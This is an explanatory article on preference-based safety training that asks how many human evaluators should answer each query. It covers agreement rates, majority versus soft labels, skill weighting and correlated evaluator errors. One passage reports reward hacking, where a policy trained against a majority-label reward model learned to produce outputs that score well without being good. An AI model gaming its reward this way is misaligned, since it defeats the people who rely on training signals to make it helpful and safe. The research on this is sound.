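# How many human evaluators per query: reliability and cost in preference-based safety training

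## Queries, evaluators and the two kinds of safety judgment

Preference-based safety training uses human judgments of an AI system's outputs to make the system, usually a large language model, helpful and safe. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read the model's outputs and answer simple questions about them, most often which of two responses is better. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of output they preferred. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input.

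A query is one question about one output or one pair of outputs, and the people who answer it are evaluators (many papers write "annotators", "raters" or "crowdworkers"). Evaluators make mistakes and disagree with each other, so anyone who collects judgments has to decide how many evaluators should answer each query. If every answer costs the same, a budget for 30,000 answers can buy one answer to each of 30,000 queries, three answers to each of 10,000, or 300 answers to each of 100. Which of these gives the best policy depends on how training uses the answers.

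### One prompt, three questions

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a large safety dataset from Peking University. In one example it gives, a user asks for the most effective way to break into a government database and steal classified information. Responses A and B both recommend deceptive emails. Evaluators found A more helpful and B more harmless. They also judged each response by itself and marked both as unsafe, at the highest of three severity levels. A could be rated more helpful despite being unsafe because helpfulness here covers accuracy, information and instruction-following, but not harm.

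The two comparisons are pairwise judgments, while the verdict on a single response is an absolute judgment of whether it is safe enough. Training needs both because a comparison ranks two outputs without showing whether either is acceptable. In a second entry, for example, a user wants to bribe an official. Response A explains how, while response B points out that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Evaluators found B more harmless in both this entry and the database entry, but B is safe only in the bribery case.

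In practice, evaluators make the absolute judgment first. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had evaluators check each question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, and label the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The evaluators then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when a single overall preference had to cover both. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so even the higher figures imply a good deal of noise in each answer.

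The absolute question seems easier. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier dataset from the same university, reports 81.68% agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label and 60.91% on which response is more harmless. This is probably because many outputs are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, while many pairs contain two responses that are about equally harmful.

### From votes to scores

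Each answer is a one-bit vote. To learn from votes, a training procedure needs an assumption about how they arise from the quality of the outputs, and most RLHF work uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a hidden score R. The probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B is then

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

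If two outputs have equal scores, a single evaluator has a 50% chance of picking either one. If the scores differ by 1, the evaluator picks the better output with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and so picks the worse one about 27 times in 100. The chance of picking the better output rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

For a longer interaction, the score is a return. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat a conversation as a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Each step earns a helpfulness reward between 0 and 1, and the return is the sum of these rewards, with step t weighted by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1. A second sum of the same form measures safety. Evaluators sense these returns but never report them as numbers. A link function gives the assumed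 probability that an evaluator prefers one trajectory to another, based on the difference in their returns. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, but Liu and colleagues allow any known smooth, increasing curve that gives 50% when the returns are equal and whose slope stays within set limits.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores. Add 10 to every score in a dataset and each predicted vote stays the same, so no quantity of harmlessness comparisons can locate the line between safe and unsafe. Dai and colleagues solve this with an imaginary response that sits exactly on the line and has a score of zero. An evaluator who labels an output unsafe is, in effect, voting that it is more harmful than the imaginary one. Liu and colleagues use the same device for whole trajectories, with a safety threshold b:

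$$P(\text{judged safe})=\sigma_c(R_g-b)$$

Here R_g is the safety return of the trajectory and σ_c is the link function for absolute judgments. With a logistic curve, 73% of evaluators vote "safe" on a trajectory one point above the threshold, and half do on a trajectory at the threshold. This method requires the strong assumption that all evaluators use the same threshold. Nobody can show them the imaginary trajectory, so written guidelines, such as the list of 14 harms, have to convey the threshold.

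Most systems first use the votes to train a reward model, rather than training the policy on them directly. The reward model is a neural network that predicts a score for any output, including outputs that no person has read. Its training loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the evaluator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response one point lower. Dai and colleagues trained one network on helpfulness comparisons and a second, the cost model, on harmlessness comparisons plus the safe-or-unsafe labels. On test pairs from the first round of training, the reward model ranked 78% as the evaluators had, and the cost model 74%. The cost model reproduced 96% of the safety labels in that round and about 85%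 in the two later ones.

The Bradley-Terry recipe remains in use. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it alone to train the eight reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and reported the best results at the time on seven benchmarks. Most of their 26 million preference pairs were curated automatically, guided by a much smaller set of human-verified labels. Each human label therefore has more influence, since its errors can spread to many machine-made labels.

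A reward model can also fit the evaluators' choices badly, or give misleading rewards once the policy produces outputs unlike those in the dataset. Liu, Kline and Wei therefore leave it out and ask evaluators new queries at every training step. In their setting, the number of evaluators per query affects each step directly, with no fitted network to average out the noise.

### The Safe RLHF objective

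A policy that refuses everything is harmless and useless, while a policy that answers everything well will also explain how to break into databases. Dai and colleagues handle the conflict by treating safety as a constraint: make the policy as helpful as possible, provided that it stays on the right side of a safety threshold. In the notation of Liu, Kline and Wei,

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g(\pi)\ge b$$

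where V_r is the expected reward return of policy π and V_g is its expected safety return. A decision problem of this form, in which one expected return has to stay above a threshold while the policy maximises another, is a constrained Markov decision process. (Dai and colleagues write the constraint with costs, where high means harmful, so their inequality points the other way.)

The constraint limits only the expected cost, so the average can meet the threshold while some individual responses are dangerous. Dai and colleagues first required every response to be safe, but dropped this requirement because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee it. To compensate, they required a mean cost of −3 or lower in the second and third rounds of training, although zero is the line between safe and unsafe. Under their model, 5% of evaluators would call an output with a cost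 of exactly −3 unsafe. Later methods tighten the constraint itself. *HC-RLHF*, one of several successors listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), replaces the plain average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and keep adjusting its weight. The weight rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls once it complies. Alternating between updates to the policy and the weight in this way is called a primal-dual method. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none matched the adjustable one on both goals. After three rounds, the share of responses to their evaluation prompts that human evaluators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

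Three quantities describe how well a trained policy has solved the problem. The optimality gap is the expected reward of the best policy that meets the constraint, minus that of the trained policy. The constraint margin is the trained policy's expected safety return minus the threshold, which is positive when the policy is safe. The constraint violation is how far that return falls below the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The examples below use invented policies, a threshold of 6 and γ = 0.9, so returns lie between 0 and 10.

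| Policy | Expected reward | Expected safety return | Optimality gap | Constraint margin | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy X | 7.5 | 6.4 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Policy Y | 8.3 | 5.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Policy Y has a negative optimality gap, meaning it is more helpful than the best safe policy, but only because it breaks the constraint. A small gap therefore means little unless we also know how much the policy violates the constraint. Papers also define these measures differently. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the constraint side as an absolute distance from the best safe policy. By that measure, X is 0.4 away and Y is 0.3 away, even though X is safe and Y is not.

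### How many people answer each query

Dataset papers give several large numbers that are easy to confuse. The evaluator count M is the number of people who answer the same query. The number of queries N is the number of different outputs or pairs that people judge, in a dataset or in one training step. The total number of answers is M times N. M does not depend on the size of the workforce. If 50 people share 10,000 queries and three of them answer each query, each person gives 600 answers, but M is still 3.

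BeaverTails shows how the number of labels can differ from the number of question-answer pairs. The project used more than 70 evaluators and released two versions of its data. In the smaller version, one person labelled each pair. The larger version has 99,734 different pairs, which received 3.34 labels each on average. The abstract gives its size as 333,963 pairs, but that figure counts labels. Using that figure as N would overstate the variety of the data more than threefold.

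| Dataset | Judgment | Queries (N) | Evaluators per query (M) | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k (2023) | Absolute: safe or unsafe | 30,207 | 1 | over 70 |
| BeaverTails-330k (2023) | Absolute: safe or unsafe | 99,734 | 3.34 on average | over 70 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Pairwise: which response is better, and by how much | 40,476 | 3 to 5 | over 6,400 |

The last row comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who describe a general-purpose dataset from the chip company Nvidia. Its workforce is about 90 times as large as the BeaverTails team, yet no query received more than five evaluations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also reports three to five evaluators for the dataset's predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, which has 9,125 samples. Nvidia's practice is careful by the standards of the field, but it provides little evidence about safety data because the team filtered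 out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before anyone compared them.

The size of a workforce alone does not determine M. The 28 full-time annotators behind PKU-SafeRLHF and the 70 who worked on Safe RLHF could have given one vote per pair or twenty. These datasets still matter for current research. The experiments in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) use a 10,000-sample version of PKU-SafeRLHF and the older HH-RLHF data, which has roughly 160,000 samples.

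Quality-control reviews can also look like extra votes. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the Nvidia series, at least two people reviewed every annotation. For PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 inspected 20% of the labels and human inspectors checked 10%. A reviewer has already seen someone else's answer, so a review is weaker evidence than a fresh judgment.

The number of queries is also ambiguous, because it can mean prompts or comparisons. Dai and colleagues generated three to six responses per prompt and formed every possible pair, so three responses gave three pairs and six gave 15. One person who ranks six responses therefore supplies 15 comparisons, all on the same prompt and from the same point of view.

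Even a stated M may differ from the number of votes used in training. Wang and colleagues asked evaluators to score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They then kept the three scores closest to each other and discarded the rest. If five people answer +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, the procedure keeps the first three, averages them to 1.67 and records a 2, meaning that the second response is better. The vote share, which is the fraction of evaluators who give a particular answer, rises from three in five to three in three for the second response. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement in their released data partly to this filtering. Estimating the strength of a preference from the votes would require the discarded scores as well.

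## What each additional independent vote adds to a label

Five people who compare the same two responses may split three to two, and another five might split the other way. To see how much extra votes help, suppose that a fraction p of all potential evaluators would choose response A, and that we ask M of them at random. Each vote is then an independent draw with probability p of favouring A. This assumption fails when evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that mainstream reward models rely on it, often without anyone noticing.

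Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, model each evaluator as having a personal bias towards or against each response and always answering a given comparison the same way. In this model, the only randomness is in which evaluator is asked, so a second vote adds information only if it comes from a different person.

### The error of a vote share

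Let X be 1 if an evaluator chooses A and 0 otherwise. The average of X is p. Since X² equals X, the average of X² is also p, and the variance of a single vote is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent votes add up, so the total number of votes for A has variance Mp(1 − p). The vote share is that total divided by M, which divides the variance by M²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

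The standard error of the vote share, or its typical error, shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluators, so halving it takes four times the votes. For a pair that splits the population 73 to 27, it is 0.44 with one evaluator, 0.26 with three, 0.20 with five, 0.10 with 20 and 0.05 with 80. Adding three evaluators reduces the error by 0.22 when there was only one, but by less than 0.001 when there were already 100.

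With few votes, the share is also coarse, since three evaluators can only produce 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. On the 73/27 pair, all three choose A 39% of the time (0.73³), so the pair often looks unanimous even though 27% of people would choose B. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses vote shares this coarse as training targets, from a dataset with three to five evaluators per response.

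### How often the majority is right

Many teams keep only the winning answer. Let q be the chance that one evaluator picks the answer that most of the population would pick. Three evaluators produce the right majority if all three are right, with probability q³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability q²(1 − q). For any odd M, the same counting gives

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M}\binom{M}{k}q^k(1-q)^{M-k}$$

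This is the basis of the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. If q is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as M grows.

| Evaluators (M) | q = 0.55 | q = 0.73 | q = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Suppose 2k − 1 people have voted and two more join them. The newcomers can change the result only if the two sides are one vote apart and both newcomers back the side that is behind. Subtracting the cases where they spoil a correct majority from those where they rescue a wrong one leaves a gain of

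$$(2q-1)\binom{2k-1}{k}\,[q(1-q)]^k$$

At q = 0.84, the second and third evaluators together add 9.1 percentage points to the accuracy of the majority vote, the fourth and fifth add 3.7, and the sixth and seventh add 1.7. At q = 0.55, the same three steps add 2.5, 1.8 and 1.5 points. The gain from adding evaluators therefore shrinks quickly when they are accurate, while for weak evaluators it is small from the start and shrinks more slowly.

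Adding a second evaluator without a third does not make a majority label more accurate. If the two agree, the label is the one the first would have given alone, and if they disagree, a coin toss has to decide. If each evaluator is correct with probability q, the label's accuracy is q² + q(1 − q), which equals q. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes this problem in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule would have decided the "expert majority" on half of the dataset.

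Close pairs need far more votes. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, q has to exceed one half by about 1.645 standard errors, which gives

$$M\approx\frac{2.71\,q(1-q)}{(q-\tfrac12)^2}$$

A 55/45 pair therefore needs roughly 270 votes, while a 73/27 pair needs 11 and a 51/49 pair needs almost 6,800. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55/45 split corresponds to a score difference of only 0.2. If that model is right, labeling the worse output as better does little harm, because the two are almost equally good.

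The theorem also implies that if q is below one half, additional votes make the label more likely to be wrong. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, although they had been told that lying isn't helpful. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer such a response. One evaluator has a 40% chance of rejecting it, but a majority of five has only a 32% chance.

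### Agreement rates and accuracy

Without an answer key, nobody can measure q directly. Papers usually report how often two evaluators agree instead, and readers can easily mistake that figure for accuracy. If two evaluators are each right with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate a is therefore

$$a=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

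If two evaluators agree 73% of the time, that implies each is right about 84% of the time. Agreement is lower than accuracy because a mistake by either evaluator alone makes them disagree.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that the contractors who labelled its training data agreed 72.6% of the time. These contractors had passed a screening test. A separate group, hired without the test to check whether the results generalised, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not produce a more consistent team here. The two rates imply individual accuracies of 84% and 87%.

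Anthropic's early figure of about 63%, often quoted alongside these, measures agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' implied accuracy is 63% if the researchers never err, 69% if the researchers are right 84% of the time, and 75% if both groups are equally accurate. Anthropic selected its main crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and conversations, and did not filter them by agreement.

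Applying the formula to the BeaverTails figures gives a rough idea of what extra votes would add to safety labels.

| Judgment | Agreement of two evaluators | Implied accuracy of one | Implied accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, screened contractors | 72.6% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77.3% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| BeaverTails, which response is more harmless | 60.9% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
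| BeaverTails, safe or unsafe | 81.7% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

On these figures, a single safe-or-unsafe label is more reliable than a majority of five on the harmlessness comparison, which reaches 0.88. Other absolute judgments are noisier. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 assistant responses an average of 5.2 times each. Agreement between one person and the mean of the others was 0.320, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

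Converting agreement to accuracy assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs in a dataset and the population splits evenly on the rest. Two evaluators would agree 75% of the time, which converts to an accuracy of 85% for one person and 94% for a majority of three. But extra votes would not improve any of these labels, because half are already certain and the other half have no majority to find.

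Real data falls somewhere in between. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which people compared summaries of online posts. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers did so 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. On the comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The independent model predicts 79%. It also predicts that even perfect labels would match a researcher only 84% of the time, because researchers make mistakes too. The extra votes therefore helped nearly as much as the model predicts, but the team usually collected only one per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

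Agreement also varied within the project, from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who discussed comparisons with each other reached about 95%, but that figure cannot go into the formula because their votes were no longer independent.

Annotators still often disagree in recent studies. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each sample. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, two agreed on 52.54%, and all three differed on 8.29%. On average, two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed at random. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a strict protocol for a comparison task that also had four labels. They all agreed on 70 of 100 items and chose three different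 labels on only five, so two annotators agreed about 78% of the time on average. The formula above applies only to questions with two possible answers, so it can't directly convert these rates, or the one for MultiPref's five-point scale, into accuracies. Still, the contrast between the two papers suggests that a well-defined question can provide some of the benefit of extra evaluators.

### Majority labels and soft labels

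Once several people have voted, developers can record the majority answer or train on the vote share itself, which is called a soft label. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers make this choice in very different ways and often don't state their reasons.

A majority label discards the strength of the preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3-to-2 and 5-to-0 votes, which both become "A is better". Anthropic's early project lost similar information from individual crowdworkers, who could state how strong their preference was. The team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

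To train a reward model on a vote share s, we can extend the loss for a single vote to

$$-\left[s\ln P+(1-s)\ln(1-P)\right]$$

where P is the model's predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A. After a 3-to-2 vote, s is 0.6 and the loss is lowest at P = 0.6. With a majority label, s becomes 1 and the loss keeps falling as P approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Averaging the ordinary loss over the five separate votes gives exactly the soft-label loss. A soft label, together with M, therefore preserves everything in the votes except who cast them.

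A majority label exaggerates how strongly evaluators prefer the winner, and the jury theorem shows by how much. If 73% of evaluators prefer response A, a majority of five will choose A 87% of the time. A reward model that fits many such labels perfectly will learn 87%, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.9 instead of the true 1. Adding evaluators makes the choice of winner more reliable but increases the exaggeration.

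Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared Bradley-Terry reward models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels. They used four datasets with several votes per pair, counted each tie as half a vote for each side, and discarded pairs that split evenly. They trained the reward models from Llama models of three sizes and tested them on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The results below are for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, on RewardBench. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

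| Training data | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier score, vote shares | Brier score, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

Neither kind of label is consistently better at picking the winner. The large gap on MultiPref means little because the vote-share model did worse than chance there. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the order reversed (72.6% for vote shares, 69.0% for majority labels). Vote shares more consistently improved the small model's probabilities, giving a better Brier score in seven of eight cases across both benchmarks, though one of those differences was negligible. On RewardBench, three of the four majority-label models predicted probabilities less accurately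 than a constant 50% would have. PersonalLLM is weaker evidence about people because its "votes" come from ten reward models.

Fang and colleagues also trained policies against reward models built from MultiPref. The policy trained against the majority-label reward model quickly deteriorated, which they attribute to reward hacking, where a policy produces outputs that score well without being good. They report no such rapid decline for the policy that used the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. However, the policy did deteriorate quickly with another reward model trained on vote shares, which predicts both a score and its variance. Training on vote shares therefore does not guarantee that a policy will avoid reward hacking. A separate reward model scored all the outputs, and human evaluators might have rated them differently.

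The quality of a soft label depends on the votes behind it. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten classes. They measured how well a trained network predicted the full distribution of human answers, using a loss where lower is better. Training on majority labels gave a loss of 0.728, and training on vote shares gave 0.510. With only five sampled votes per image, vote shares gave 0.586, still much better than majority labels based on all the votes. Feeding the network one of the five votes at a time reduced the loss slightly, to 0.565. Classifying photographs is easier than judging harm, so the size of these gains may not carry over.

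A model that predicts human disagreement well does not necessarily write better text. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that training on soft labels produced better language models than training on binary ones. But the training methods that matched the distribution of preferences most closely did not produce the best text.

### Weighting evaluators by estimated skill

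So far every vote has counted equally, even though some evaluators are more careful or know more. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the evaluators' skill and the true labels together, with no answer key. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, and Huang and colleagues both build on it. For safe-or-unsafe labels, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each query as a first guess at the truth.
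2. For each evaluator, work out how often they answered "safe" when the guessed truth was safe, and how often when it was unsafe. These rates form the evaluator's confusion matrix.
3. Return to each query and calculate how probable each truth is, given who voted for what. To do this, multiply the overall frequency of that truth by the probability that each evaluator would have answered as they did.
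4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers settle.

In symbols, if π_t is the overall frequency of truth t and C is evaluator j's confusion matrix, step 3 gives

$$P(T_i=t\mid\text{votes})\propto\pi_t\prod_{j}C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where y_ij is evaluator j's answer to query i. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

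An evaluator's confusion matrix captures more than their overall accuracy. A cautious evaluator might catch 98% of unsafe outputs but also flag 30% of safe ones. An "unsafe" vote from this person multiplies the odds that the output is unsafe by 3.3 (0.98/0.30), and a "safe" vote multiplies the odds that it is safe by 35 (0.70/0.02). Votes from someone who marks everything as safe don't change the odds, because that person votes "safe" whether the output is safe or not.

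If each evaluator is equally accurate on both kinds of output, and both kinds are equally common, the method becomes a weighted vote. An evaluator with accuracy q has weight ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.2 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%. Suppose one evaluator with 90% accuracy votes alongside two with 60%. An equal vote is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the best evaluator alone. The weighted vote always follows the best evaluator, so it is right 90% of the time. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, however, the two weaker evaluators together outweigh the stronger one, so the weighted vote always gives the same result as an equal vote.

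Weighting therefore beats an equal vote when skill varies widely and there are enough overlapping votes to measure it. Khetan and colleagues note that projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and that the gain over a simple majority is then small. With one label per item, the method cannot work at all, because each evaluator's vote is the majority and every evaluator appears perfect. They instead train a model on the single labels, provisionally treat its predictions as correct, and give less weight to evaluators whose labels often differ from these predictions. This can work if each person labels many items and the model is accurate enough to reveal their mistakes.

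Huang and colleagues apply the original method to preference pairs with three possible answers: A, B or a tie. They drop pairs whose most probable true answer is a tie, then give more weight in training to the remaining pairs on which reliable evaluators agree. Their formula keeps each weight between one half and one, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one. They report that the whole procedure gives better results than standard training. It requires knowing who cast each vote, and *Whose Gold?* found that few preference datasets with several evaluators per item preserve that information.

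## What happens when evaluators are not independent or want different things

Suppose a chatbot supports a false claim with a realistic citation to a study that doesn't exist. If the citation fools most people, and you ask twenty more evaluators, most of them will make the same mistake. The gains from extra votes depend on evaluators' errors being unrelated. Majority voting also depends on there being one right answer, but careful people can disagree about harm because they want different things from the system.

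### The effective number of evaluators

Let ρ be the correlation between two evaluators' errors on the same query, measured over many queries. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. If a single vote has variance v, the total of M votes has variance Mv from the individual votes, plus ρv for each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of evaluators. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the vote share:

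$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{v}{M}\,[1+(M-1)\rho]$$

A panel of M_eff independent evaluators would have variance v/M_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

| Evaluators (M) | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 42.0 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
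| No limit | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

As M grows, the effective number of evaluators approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 no number of evaluators is worth more than 10 independent ones. Going from 64 evaluators to 256 costs four times as much and adds the equivalent of less than one independent evaluator. Correlation matters most when planning to put hundreds of people on each query, and much less for a panel of three, which still counts as 2.5 independent evaluators.

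The effective number describes the variance of the vote share but does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose each evaluator is right 73% of the time and ρ is 0.1. If all evaluators give one shared answer on a tenth of the queries and vote independently on the rest, a very large majority is right on 97% of queries (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.73). If the share of evaluators who answer correctly instead varies across queries according to a beta distribution, the majority is right on about 93%. With independent errors, the majority's accuracy would approach 100%.

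### Where shared errors come from

Flaws in instructions affect every evaluator who follows them. For example, anyone using the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF could pass an output whose harm fits none of them, and so could everyone else using the same list. Vague instructions can also make careful evaluators disagree. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image safety annotation, points out that people who judge "harm to others" usually don't have to say who the others are. One evaluator may picture the general public and another a particular community, and rewriting the question would help more with this disagreement than adding evaluators.

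Similar backgrounds can also lead to similar mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that language datasets disproportionately match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Fifty evaluators from one such group could all miss an insult that another group would recognise at once. Persuasive outputs can cause shared mistakes too. The same paper describes an analysis of existing preference data that found people are more likely to prefer responses that agree with a user's views. Evaluators with this preference will tend to make the same mistake when the user is wrong.

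Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk themselves are concerned with fatigue, distress and other temporary states. They suggest that evaluators under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of the judgments comes from people in such a state, and the state raises their probability of choosing response A by δ, the average vote share becomes

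$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

where p₀ is the share without the effect. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the share moves by 0.03. This shift doesn't depend on M, and it remains even if the evaluators are independent. On an evenly split pair, the standard error of an independent vote share falls to 0.03 at about 280 votes. Beyond that point, the bias is larger than the random error that additional votes could remove.

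In addition to the bias, shared working conditions can make evaluators' votes correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 evaluators in five clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. Each cluster is equivalent to 9.6 independent evaluators, and the whole workforce to about 48. If all 1,000 belonged to a single cluster, they would be equivalent to only 9.9, so a team that wants more independent votes should recruit from several vendors and regions.

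A small bias can also grow in training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, moving a vote share from 0.50 to 0.53 creates a score difference of 0.12. If the policy then maximises the learned reward minus a penalty of strength λ for departing from its starting point, this difference multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), or 3.3 at λ = 0.1.

All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from evaluators, and they note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, with little from preference ranking. The rest of the framework is a proposal that includes five predictions. One is that the preference for validating responses rises with exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires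 companies' private records. The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and sample at least five responses per prompt. A pilot on three training stages of one open model would check whether the measurements are reliable. Even a positive audit result could not show that the evaluators' state caused the pattern.

### Disagreement about what is harmful

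An evaluator who misses a dangerous instruction has made a mistake and would probably admit it. But an evaluator who finds a joke about their religion harmful, when most people don't, may give the same answer however often or carefully they read it. Researchers need many evaluators on the same query to study this kind of disagreement.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 evaluators, recruited in the United States, answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. The researchers removed 19 evaluators for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 verdicts per conversation. A yes to any question counted as an "unsafe" verdict. Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".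 A second set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings each, from evaluators in India and the United States.

Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. With 104 independent votes, the standard error of a vote share is at most 0.05, so chance can explain the disagreement only where the crowd's vote was close to even. Another hundred people from the same pool would probably reach most of the same verdicts. The experts write the guidelines for evaluators, so they may have applied a company standard where the crowd applied its own. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes, poor task design and badly chosen conversations.

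Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had the same 100 people rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). To focus on borderline cases, they generated prompts at 11 intended levels of harm and chose more from the middle. People disagreed most at medium to high levels, on prompts such as a request for the objects most often documented in self-harm incidents. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Evaluators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues argue that the effects of traits are small but systematic, and that the study's design limits them because most of the variation lies between prompts.

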